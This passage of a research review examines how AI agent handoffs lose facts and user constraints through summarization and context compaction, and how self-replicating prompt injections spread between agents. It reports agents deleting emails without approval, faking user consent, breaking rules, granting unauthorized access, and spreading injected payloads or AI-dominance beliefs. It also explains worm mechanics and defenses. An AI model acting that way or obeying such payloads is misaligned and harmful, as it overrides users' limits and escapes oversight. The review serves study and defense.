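Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each kind of text. Participants read either an original or a version that had gone through 100 steps and the extra step for human readers. On four factual questions about the library article, those who read the original averaged 81% correct, and those who read the altered version averaged 42%.

This drop reflects information missing from the text more than forgetting. Only 1% of the second group could identify the councilman who had voted against the plan. Their other answers match what usually survived in the chains less closely. 88% knew how many residents supported the plan, although percentages rarely survived, and only 2% knew how many jobs it would create, although quantities usually did. The participants may all have read the same final text, which happened to include the poll result but not the number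 of jobs. Participants' rating of whether they had enough information fell only from 3.49 to 2.86 on a seven-point scale.

The higher credibility ratings come from a separate experiment with the sweetener texts. Participants rated a hedged original at 3.78 for credibility and its rewritten version at 4.42. For an assertive original, the rating rose from 3.42 to 4.31. Participants also found the rewritten versions' level of confidence more appropriate, although they couldn't check it against the evidence. Since the researchers had exaggerated the originals' hedging or confidence, a moderate version by a human editor might have done just as well. No experiment tested both credibility and loss of facts on the same text, so these results don't show that people find a text more credible when it has lost facts.

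Participants noticed the loss of balance. Agreement that the campus-speaker text presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46 out of 7. Support for hosting the speaker hardly changed, but participants were less confident in their opinions.

### When another agent reads the text

An agent may act on an inflated claim without checking where it came from. Some memory software extracts "facts" from conversations and stores them for later use. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), this process turned a casual, hedged remark into a confident, dated statement, and an agent then granted someone unauthorized access because of it. The agent's decision depended on how certain the wording was. It granted access just as readily for a bare assertion as for one with a named source or a forged authority.

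The format of a handoff can also remove doubt before any paraphrasing. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a system that interviews an author, stores the information in a structured record, and answers a recipient's questions from it. The record did not adequately separate stated facts from inferences and uncertain claims, so the answers presented them all with equal confidence. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a search query or an intermediate result shows what an agent decided but not how close the decision was.

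Adding a confidence score to each handoff would help only partly. *LProp* (2026) argues that a score leaves out the alternatives the first agent considered, which the next agent may need in order to revise the decision. If a radiologist was torn between fluid and scarring but reported only "fluid, 70% confident", the next agent would know there was doubt but not that scarring was the alternative.

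*Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) proposes changing how a system records what people tell it. The system could, for example, store the speaker, the degree of certainty and the alternatives in separate fields. In Zeng's relays, fixed fields helped a weak model keep facts over several steps. They might also help it preserve doubt, but Zeng tested them only on definite facts and instructions.

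## Why summaries drop instructions and prohibitions

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that an AI agent had deleted emails from her inbox without permission. The agent was OpenClaw, whose website advertises that it clears inboxes and manages calendars (Ahmed 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her posts. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it "triggered compaction", and during the compaction, she wrote, "it lost my original instruction".

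Accounts differ on the damage. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it reportedly tried to delete emails. The explanation comes from Yue, who was not sure it was complete. She had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings files, but thought she might have missed one. A lost instruction would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after she told it to stop.

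Yue's instruction was a side constraint, a standing rule about how a task may be done. After the compaction, the agent still had the task of cleaning up an inbox but had apparently lost the constraint.

### Repeating the email request

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and tools to read, send and delete them. The user asked for suggestions on what to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software replaced it with a summary, using OpenClaw's summarizing prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, and never approved a deletion.

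Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction (37%).

The hundred sessions come from only 20 runs. The researchers saved each run at the moment of compaction and continued it five times, with a different wording of "Keep going" each time. Only five of the 20 summaries kept the instruction, and the percentages are less precise than they would be with 100 separate runs.

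In a second version, the scripted user repeated the instruction right after the compaction. The summary and the mailbox were unchanged, so this is the cleanest test of the missing instruction's effect. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

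The repeated instruction may have worked less well than the original because of how the summary described the task. In one session, the summary described it as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had only asked for suggestions. An agent that reads this description, followed by an instruction not to act, has conflicting information about its job.

### What a single compaction keeps

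Wang and colleagues then tested 15 side constraints, such as an instruction to show the user each draft before sending it. They inserted one constraint at a time into the first user message of records of about 100,000 tokens each, using 50 records each of chat, tool use and online research. They used GPT-5.4 to check whether each summary still included the constraint. A person labelled 50 of the summaries without seeing GPT-5.4's results, and all 50 labels matched.

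On average, 17% of the constraints survived. The table shows how much this varied. Anthropic's prompt instructs the model to include anything that would help it continue, such as the current state and next steps. Pi's prompt, which OpenClaw uses, also has a heading for constraints and preferences.

| Summarizing model and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
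| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The 17% also includes two methods that don't write a summary. One keeps only the last five turns and the other deletes individual tokens, and both lost nearly every constraint. The rate also varies between systems. The four open-weight combinations in the table average 9%, while GPT-5.4-mini averages 50%, even though its records were more than twice as long.

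Chat was hardest for most of the summarizers, probably because the summaries were so short. The researchers built each chat record by joining about 128 separate conversations. With Pi's prompt, gpt-oss summarized each record in fewer than 500 tokens on average, which is less than four tokens per conversation.

The summaries stayed about the same length however long the history was, so a longer history left less space for each detail. On the tool-use records, retention reached about 90% with histories of 10,000 tokens, while at 100,000 tokens the best open-weight combination kept 36%.

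Constraints also survived more often when they appeared later in the conversation. With gpt-oss and Pi's prompt, 36% survived when they were in the first user message, 57% in the middle one and 80% in the last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the constraint and the request to summarize, which comes at the end. To test this, they halved the history, which brings an early constraint much closer to the request but hardly moves a late one. Retention rose to 59% for the first message and 70% for the middle one, but only to 81% for the last. Users naturally state their rules at the start, where they were least likely to survive.

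Users can make a constraint a little more likely to survive. With gpt-oss and Anthropic's prompt, summaries of the tool-use records kept a plainly worded constraint 9% of the time. This rose to 22% when the constraint began with "This is an important constraint", to 19% with "For the rest of this session", and to 24% with both. Repeating a constraint in up to ten messages helped considerably, but going beyond thirty added almost nothing. The kind of constraint also made some difference. Preferences, such as using metric units, tended to survive best, and rules about procedure, such as searching the web before every answer, survived worst.

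The researchers may have made the losses larger by inserting the constraints into finished records, where the assistant had never seen them. A summarizer might find an instruction to reply only in bullet points, followed by hundreds of replies in ordinary paragraphs, and reasonably conclude that the instruction no longer applied.

The researchers therefore also collected 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, along with the records of coding agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints, so artificial insertion can't be the main reason for the losses. This test did not include GPT-5.4-mini.

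### Long tasks with many compactions

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) followed stronger models through tasks that take hours. In ProgramBench, one of their three benchmarks, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first message contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. The agent summarizes its own history, using a prompt that explicitly asks for constraints that should persist. A judge model checked which rules each summary still included.

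| Model | Rules missing per summary, of three | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

These figures probably understate how often rules are dropped. When one of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts, most disagreements were over rules that the judge had counted as kept and the researcher had counted as missing.

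On average across the three models, 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth, 2.41 after the fifteenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Salle and colleagues say the losses compound because nothing in the task restates a rule once a summary has dropped it.

Compounding must play some part, but the average probably overstates its effect. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run across the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times. The later points on the curve must therefore come mostly from the two GPT models, whose summaries already lacked more than one rule after the first compaction. Part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 would then reflect which runs lasted long enough to be counted.

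The loss of the rules against cheating did not show up in the benchmark scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software compacted the history early and often or late and rarely. An agent that has lost track of its work can reread the files it has written, but it could not recover the rules this way because they were not in any file.

### Reconciling 17% with 81%

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which a person worked with an agent and the history was compacted at least once. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied, and a judge checked whether the next summary conveyed them. The judge found that the summaries conveyed 81% of the constraints, nearly five times the rate in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

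More than a third of these constraints described a feature the user wanted, so they were not side constraints, and the summaries lost only 6% of them. The summaries lost 36% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of the limits on what the agent might change, such as leaving a certain file alone. They therefore kept about 64% of the kinds of instruction that Wang and colleagues tested, and this is the figure to compare with 17%.

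The choice of model could explain most of the remaining gap. In the ProgramBench runs, which used the same rules, prompt and judge for every model, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries kept 83% of the rules and GPT-5.3-Codex's kept 9%. Both headline figures fall within that range. The real sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while most of the summarizers in Wang and colleagues' experiment were much smaller models.

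The judges also applied different standards. In the real sessions, a constraint counted as kept if the summary stated or clearly implied it, while Wang and colleagues' judge required a stated instruction. A second judge re-examined the real sessions and found a loss of 24.5% instead of 19%. The 81% is the share of constraints kept in the next summary after they were extracted, so it doesn't show how many would last through ten summaries.

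A user of a strong coding agent can therefore expect one compaction to keep most instructions but lose perhaps a third of the prohibitions. With a small model and a very long history, the user is safer assuming that any instruction given at the beginning is gone.

### Why prohibitions disappear first

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on the information it will need to continue. It needs a description of what it is building and what remains to be done, but it can continue without the prohibitions, though it may then do the work wrongly. The Riverside chains lost the objections to the plan in much the same way, as the story still made sense without them.

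Prohibitions also leave fewer traces than requests. If an agent builds a button the user asked for, the code is in the project and the history mentions the button repeatedly, but if it obeys a rule against deletions, the user's original sentence may be the only evidence of the rule. Wang and colleagues' results from GitHub issues fit this explanation. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5% of the constraints from those issues, against at most 0.4% of the inserted ones, because agents sometimes restated a real constraint while they worked.

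The evidence doesn't isolate this mechanism. Salle and colleagues' comparison of real constraints did not control for how early or how often the user stated each one, and users probably talk more about the features they want than about the files they want left alone. Feature requests might therefore last longer because users repeat them more often.

The prompts, too, are only part of the problem. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt asking for every constraint that should continue to apply, retention in the chat records rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3, but most constraints still disappeared. To keep a constraint, a summarizer first has to find one sentence among 100,000 tokens and recognize it as a standing rule.

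### Whether a lost rule leads to a broken one

Chen (2026) tested this directly in *Governance Decay*, using nine scenarios on seven models. Each scenario gave the agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then a stretch of ordinary work, and then a request it could fulfill only by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's final action, for instance by looking at the recipient's address.

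With the full history, no agent broke the rule. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen left the rule out from the start, agents broke it in an average of 47% of episodes.

In 81 of these episodes, three judge models voted on whether the summary still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule in the 18 episodes where it had survived, but broke it in 40% of the 63 where it had not. Rules might survive more often in easier scenarios, so Chen also edited the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary.

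Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule, with 15 episodes for each pair of models.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1 behaved well only when it worked from its own summaries. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent. The claim about the summarizer is convincing, but the claim about the agent goes too far, because the three agents ranged from 33% to 93% when they worked from DeepSeek's summaries.

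Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules particular to one organization, such as a spending limit of $100, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models learn the general norms in training, so they can still follow them when the text no longer mentions them, whereas they can get a spending limit only from the text.

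Chen's summaries were deliberately short, which makes the problem worse. As the limit tightened from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that included the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Violations also rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds. The effect also appeared outside Chen's own software. With the summarizing component of LangMem, a memory library for agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule in 95% of 20 episodes and GLM-5.1 in 70%.

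All of Chen's scenarios end with a request for the forbidden action. Such requests may be rare in ordinary work. In Salle and colleagues' ProgramBench runs, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases after a summary had dropped it and in 0.3% of cases when the summary had kept it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). In 10 of the 12 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it did so before the first compaction, so compaction can't explain most of its cheating.

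In the real coding sessions, half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. Agents violated 7 of the 24 that did become relevant (29%), compared with 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept (19%). This difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.28).

Summaries dropped 19% of the constraints, about half of those came up again, and agents violated them about 10 percentage points more often. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of one additional violation per hundred constraints, or one per 17 sessions, since each session had about six constraints. The 10-point difference is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero or several times higher.

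The risk is much greater when the forbidden action is the natural next step. In an inbox cleanup, the agent has just listed the emails to delete, so deleting them is the obvious way to continue. That may be why Wang and colleagues saw unrequested deletions in 37% of the sessions that had lost the instruction.

### Rules that agents work out for themselves

Agents learn some rules from experience rather than from a user. An agent may discover, for instance, that a certain test fails unless another program is running. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) studied such rules with 56 small text games, each scored from 0 to 5. In one game, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to find out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. Given only the designer's note, which states all the rules in at most 300 characters, each of the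 six models tested averaged at least 4.6.

Liu compared a single agent that played eight games and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played one game and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Every model learned less in the chain. For four of the six models, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after four games.

To find the cause, Liu changed what the agents could read. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores in the last four games on the ten worlds (games with their own rules) where the chain had lost the most.

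| What the next player receives | Score |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length written from the record of all earlier games | 3.47 |
| The record of all earlier games | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all earlier games | 4.24 |

Replacing one agent with another did not lower the score as long as the new agent could read the full record. Compressing that record into 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note instead of the full record lowered it by a further 1.82. Notes written from the full record recovered 70% of the loss. The share recovered was 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Liu chose these worlds because the losses there were so large, which tends to exaggerate the effect. For GPT-6.1 Sol on all 56 worlds, the share was 61%.

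When a note by GPT-6.1 Sol stated a fact correctly, the next note did too in 89% of cases, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. Liu's explanation is that many rules become clear only after several games. An agent that has played once has seen a lamp blink but doesn't know that it matters, so it leaves the blink out of its note. The next agent sees a different lamp and has nothing to compare it with.

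An inferred rule is therefore lost in a different way from a user's prohibition. The prohibition was stated in full until a summary dropped it, whereas the inferred rule was never written down because the evidence for it disappeared before anyone had inferred the rule.

Changing the writer's instructions hardly helped. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the inherited note raised its score on the ten worlds from 1.65 to 1.98, while asking for a list of confirmed, excluded and open points lowered it slightly to 1.57. A note of 1,500 characters raised it to 3.83, probably because it had room for observations the writer couldn't yet explain.

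### Keeping rules outside the summary

The most effective way to preserve rules that a user has stated is to store them separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and decide whether it contained an instruction that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. The model added any such instruction to a list, which the software attached to the end of every summary.

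| Records | Constraints in the ordinary summary | Constraints in the separate list | Compliance with the summary alone | Compliance with the list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Compliance is the percentage of two-option questions on which gpt-oss chose the answer that met the constraint, so guessing would give about 50%. Reading the user messages took at most 13 seconds per record.

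The list even did better than keeping the whole history. When gpt-oss had the full history, with the constraint in the first message, it complied only 59 to 71% of the time. A larger context window would therefore not solve the problem, because a model can also overlook a rule in a long text. Chen's agents followed every rule when they had the full history, but the only history whose length Chen gives was short, at about 5,900 tokens.

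The results may somewhat overstate how well the method works. In the standard version of the test, every constraint began with "For the rest of this session", which is the kind of cue the small model was set up to detect. Yue's instruction had no such opening. The researchers don't report how the list performed on the constraints from GitHub issues. Retention also doesn't count false entries, such as a one-time request recorded as a permanent rule. The method as described only adds to the list, so if Yue had approved the deletions later, the list would still have included the instruction to wait.

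Losing a constraint on actions, such as not sending messages on the user's behalf, can do the most damage, but the list was least complete for these constraints. It included 88% of them on average and 83% in chat.

Chen tested a similar method that stores each rule word for word and puts it back after every compaction. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models, and the method added about 47 tokens. The agents did not become too cautious, as they completed 99% of requests that the rule allowed, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history. The method only works for rules that someone has stated in a form that software can copy.

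A simpler fix is to put the rule in the system message, the instructions that the operator writes before the conversation begins, because many systems never summarize it. When Chen put the rule there, compaction had no effect on violations. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it was in the agent's memory, and 33 when it came from a tool. After the deletions, according to Windows Central, OpenClaw apologized to Yue and told her it had saved her instruction to memory as a hard rule. Chen's result suggests that this protects her only if the software puts that memory back into the context after each compaction.

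Storing a rule doesn't guarantee that the agent obeys it, as the 13 sessions with a repeated instruction show. Software can enforce the rule for a few actions. In Wang and colleagues' mailbox, the delete tool didn't require approval, so the instruction was the only safeguard. A tool that asked the user before deleting would have prevented all of those deletions, regardless of what the summary kept.

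None of this helps with rules that an agent has yet to work out, because they can't be listed yet. Liu recommends keeping the full record outside the agent's working context and giving it to whichever model writes the next summary. The agent can still work from a short note, but the note no longer depends on what earlier summaries included.

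## How injected instructions spread between agents

A chain of agents can lose a user's instruction or pass along one that no user gave. In a prompt injection, someone places text in an email, web page or file so that a model reading it will treat it as an instruction. Most injections target only the agent that reads them. Those that also include an instruction to forward the text to other agents can spread like a computer worm.

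### When an instruction spreads

For an injection to spread, an agent has to read it, obey it, reproduce it in its own output and deliver that output to another agent. An attack on a single agent needs only the first two steps. For the injection to keep spreading, the output must still contain a request to pass the text on, worded so that the next agent will follow it.

Epidemiologists describe spread with a reproduction number, $R$, which is the average number of new infections that each infected individual causes. A rough version for agents is

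$$R = \text{contacts} \times P(\text{copying}) \times P(\text{obeying})$$

Contacts are the other agents that read an infected agent's output. The first probability is the chance that the output keeps the instruction intact, and the second is the chance that a reader then follows it. To use invented numbers, suppose an agent has 5 contacts and each obeys an intact instruction half the time. If copying succeeds with probability 0.8, $R$ is 2.0, and the fifth generation has 32 new infections on average. If copying succeeds with probability 0.3, $R$ is 0.75, and the outbreak reaches an average of four agents, including the first.

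When $R$ is only slightly above 1, a much smaller loss is enough to stop the spread. At $R = 1.1$, a fall in copying from 0.80 to 0.72 lowers $R$ to 0.99, and the outbreak eventually dies out.

More contacts can make up for poor copying or strong resistance. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) applies this reasoning to Claude Opus 4.6, which obeyed 10.7% of injections in one benchmark. An infected agent would need ten contacts for $R$ to exceed 1, and with twenty the chance of an outbreak would be 85%. On a forum where every agent reads every post, eleven agents are enough to give each one ten contacts. The calculation assumes that every agent that obeys an injection also passes on a working copy. If only 30% did, the threshold would be 32 contacts.

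Infections also spread more unevenly than the average suggests. If an agent writes one garbled message and sends it to five others, all five copies fail. With the first set of numbers above, an infected agent would infect nobody about 8% of the time if each copy failed independently, but about 23% of the time if all its contacts read the same copy. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that a few agents did most of the spreading among simulated assistants, and that the largest spreaders infected most of their contacts through a single shared artifact.

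An infection can also persist by spreading between two kinds of agents, even if it would die out in either kind alone. If each agent infects on average 0.5 agents of its own kind and 0.6 of the other, $R$ is 0.5 within each kind but 1.1 overall. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives a similar invented example in which isolating agents and limiting what they store reduces $R$ from 1.092 to 0.381.

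### From email assistants to working agents

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) demonstrated a worm called Morris II on email assistants that looked up old messages when writing new ones. A hostile email entered one assistant's database. When the assistant later retrieved the email, its text made the assistant leak confidential data and send the same instructions into other assistants' databases. In the conference version (Cohen, 2025), each infected client compromised 20 new clients within one to three days.

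*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested teams in which one agent read a hostile document and the others worked on its output in turn. When each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, an injection without a request to replicate seldom got past the second agent. A self-replicating injection could spread further, but its success rate was about 20% lower than when every agent saw the full message history. Some attacks failed because an agent copied the instructions incompletely. GPT-4o made this error less often than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a model that relays messages more accurately can also spread injections more effectively.

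Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. The infection reached all 10 agents in about 5 turns and all 50 in about 11. In another version, the agents' memory system rated the hostile message as unimportant. The agents soon stopped retrieving it, and the infection died out after three turns.

These systems were simplified, but in *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw, the software that deleted emails from Yue's inbox, on an isolated network. Across the five models tested, 63% of 2,250 attempts succeeded, and infections spread through up to five handoffs.

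The researchers compared three ways of carrying the instructions: a link to a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace, and the text of a message. Add-ons worked best, succeeding 82% of the time. A link or add-on gives every victim the same file, while a model has to write out a message again at each handoff. Zhang and colleagues found that chains faded mainly because models gradually distorted the text. If an agent passes on a link, only the address has to survive exactly, because the page holds an unaltered copy of the instructions.

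Injected instructions can also spread through shared code. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 incidents, includes AgentHopper, a demonstration that spread between coding assistants through code repositories.

### Spread by persuasion

In *Mind Viruses* (August 2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied what happens when one agent has to persuade the next through ordinary messages. They used a language model to write the payloads (the content the agents were meant to adopt and pass on) and to revise them based on how well they spread.

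The first experiment used a team of six coding agents. One was infected from the start and could only send messages. The payloads were four beliefs. Two were mostly harmless, about the welfare of whales and of AI systems. The two harmful ones were that one country should dominate and that AI should dominate. After 30 turns, a judge model read each agent's memory file and counted the agent as infected only if the file clearly advocated the belief.

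The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The harmless beliefs spread more widely. In one run, Claude Haiku agents started writing code to translate whale sounds instead of doing their assigned work. Infections were much rarer when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to persuade the rest.

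The second experiment tested longer chains. At each handoff, an infected agent and a clean one could exchange messages over ten turns each. The software then erased the conversation, leaving only the agents' files. Each newly infected agent then met another clean one, so the payload had to survive being retold and written down. Most of these tests used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Some payloads in this experiment were beliefs, and others were actions:

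- creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency
- secretly changing how the agent's code-saving commands worked
- deleting a user's files
- running an installation script from an unknown source

Beliefs often changed over ten handoffs. A message about the agents' dependence on American technology, for example, became one about their dependence on Linux servers. Papadopoulos and colleagues say this happened because agents mixed the message with the default description of their own personality and retold it in their own words, often in a form the next agent would find more acceptable. Yet the infection rate did not fall as the belief faded. Agents still passed on what was left, so a request to share a message can outlast its original content.

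Requests to share the text verbatim kept payloads from being lost in this way. The successful action payloads all contained such a request, and their infection rates stayed nearly constant after a small drop at the second handoff. In a longer test, all four were still spreading after 20 handoffs. This fits Zeng's finding that an instruction to repeat the text verbatim helps ordinary messages survive a relay. But the main evidence comes from comparing different payloads, which is weaker than testing the same payload with and without the request.

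Two of the four action payloads gradually accumulated changes over the 20 handoffs, while most surviving copies of the other two were identical to the original. Some altered versions spread better than the originals, so occasional copying errors in a self-replicating instruction can make an outbreak worse. Summary chains have no comparable process, because a version that keeps a poll result does not produce more copies than one that drops it.

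Where an agent stored the instructions also mattered. The table shows the results when infected agents met clean ones in the action-payload tests.

| Where the infected agent's instructions were | Clean agent became infected | Infected agent failed to pass them on | Clean agent did not adopt them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed by the researchers in the first agent's startup file | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Saved by a later agent in its startup file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
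| Saved by a later agent in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The software loads the startup file into the agent's instructions at the beginning of each session. An agent has to open other files itself and may overlook or dismiss what they contain. With five contacts, the infection rates in the last two rows would give $R$ values of 2.75 and 0.85. The choice of file may not explain all of the difference, since models that were less likely to change their startup file may also have been less likely to spread the instructions.

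Several other conditions stopped or slowed the spread. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on the action payloads even when the researchers put them in its startup file, although GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with coding tasks often focused on those tasks and didn't pass anything on. A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped the action payloads completely. The researchers then tried more than 150 payloads designed to overcome the warning in Claude Haiku, and none got past the first handoff.

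Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched about 700,000 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, after filtering out a large spam campaign. They found about 2,000 posts that tried to start this kind of spread, but no clear case of an instruction passing between agents over several handoffs. In the most prominent case, seven accounts produced most of the posts, and activity fell soon after they stopped. The researchers conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

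### Why a hostile instruction can outlast a user's

Agents often leave a user's prohibition out of their summaries because they can continue the task without it. An attacker can keep a hostile instruction from being dropped in the same way by including a request to copy it. A user who tells an agent to ask before deleting emails seldom also tells it to repeat the rule in every summary and pass it to every other agent.

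An attacker can also make an instruction look essential to the task. In *INFUSE*, a set of 40 computing tasks and 56 attacks, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as necessary parts of the user's job. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so an attack can succeed without noticeably disrupting the user's work. A summarizer that keeps whatever the agent needs to continue might well keep such an instruction too.

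The attacker can also send many versions and needs only one to work, while a user normally states a rule once. But none of these experiments compared how long a user's rule and a hostile instruction lasted in the same history.

The request to spread also makes the attack easier to recognize. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described one payload as a worm because it contained instructions to rewrite other agents' files. The warning in the *Mind Viruses* experiments probably worked for the same reason, since every payload that spread well had to include a prominent request to pass it on. An attack on a single agent doesn't need this request, so it can be harder to spot.

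### Rewriting as a filter

Since distortion can end an outbreak, one possible defense is to paraphrase or summarize everything an agent reads. This should work against attacks that depend on an exact sequence of characters, because almost any change of wording breaks them. But most of the attacks above are requests in plain language, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. To remove such a request, the paraphrasing model has to judge that it doesn't belong in the text.

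Nguyen and colleagues tested this defense on five models. Before an agent read a file or the output of a command, the same model rewrote it as neutral, factual information while keeping code, file paths and numbers unchanged. They compared rewriting with other defenses on 20 attacks and up to ten tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable on them.

| Defense | Average attack success |
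|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Safety classifier, Llama Guard | 44.0% |
| Safety classifier, Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Rewriting incoming text | 41.9% |
| Labels marking text from outside sources | 25.7% |
| Repeated reminders to follow only the user's task | 14.3% |

Rewriting made attacks slightly more successful for two models, by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 for Qwen2.5-14B. These increases may not be real, because the researchers tested rewriting on only seven of the ten tasks for these models and compared the results with a baseline from all ten. The same mismatch makes the average reduction of 16.3 points approximate.

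The weak result is still easy to explain, because many of the attacks asked the agent to change a setting or run a command, and the rewriting model was told to preserve exactly those details. The model also had to read the hostile text, so it could have followed the injected instructions itself.

If rewriting reduced obedience by the same proportion in the earlier illustration, $R$ would fall from 2.0 to about 1.4, and the outbreak would continue. With the reminders, it would fall to about 0.5. A defense can therefore end an outbreak without stopping every attack, as long as it reduces $R$ below 1. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the attacks in *INFUSE* did not replicate and the tasks were unusually vulnerable.

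Other filters remove content deliberately. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one in which a model receives the user's task and a tool's output, then removes any instruction unrelated to the task. This is better defined than paraphrasing, but an instruction that looks like a necessary part of the task could still get through. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes passing on only the data the agent needs. The paper reports that agents using this method completed at least as many tasks under attack as those with other defenses. However, Qwen3-32B did best on ordinary tasks without any defense but worst once defenses were added, which the paper attributes to errors caused by the defenses' complexity.

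Filters can also remove legitimate instructions, such as the steps in a software manual that the user wants the agent to follow. *CausalArmor* (2026) notes that filters can delete information needed for the task, and that running them on every piece of incoming text adds delay. Even a low rate of false alarms can be a burden. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi's detector for Morris II caught every worm in their tests but wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages, or 150 in every 10,000.

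The other defenses in the *INFUSE* test also had drawbacks. The reminders lowered Gemma-3-12B's task completion by 16.9 points but raised Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's by 42.4. In a separate test, two systems that limited which commands an agent could run did not clearly reduce attacks, although Nguyen and colleagues tested adapted versions of both. Models trained to resist injection did better. For Llama-3.3-70B, this training reduced the attack success rate from 29.6% to 7.8%.

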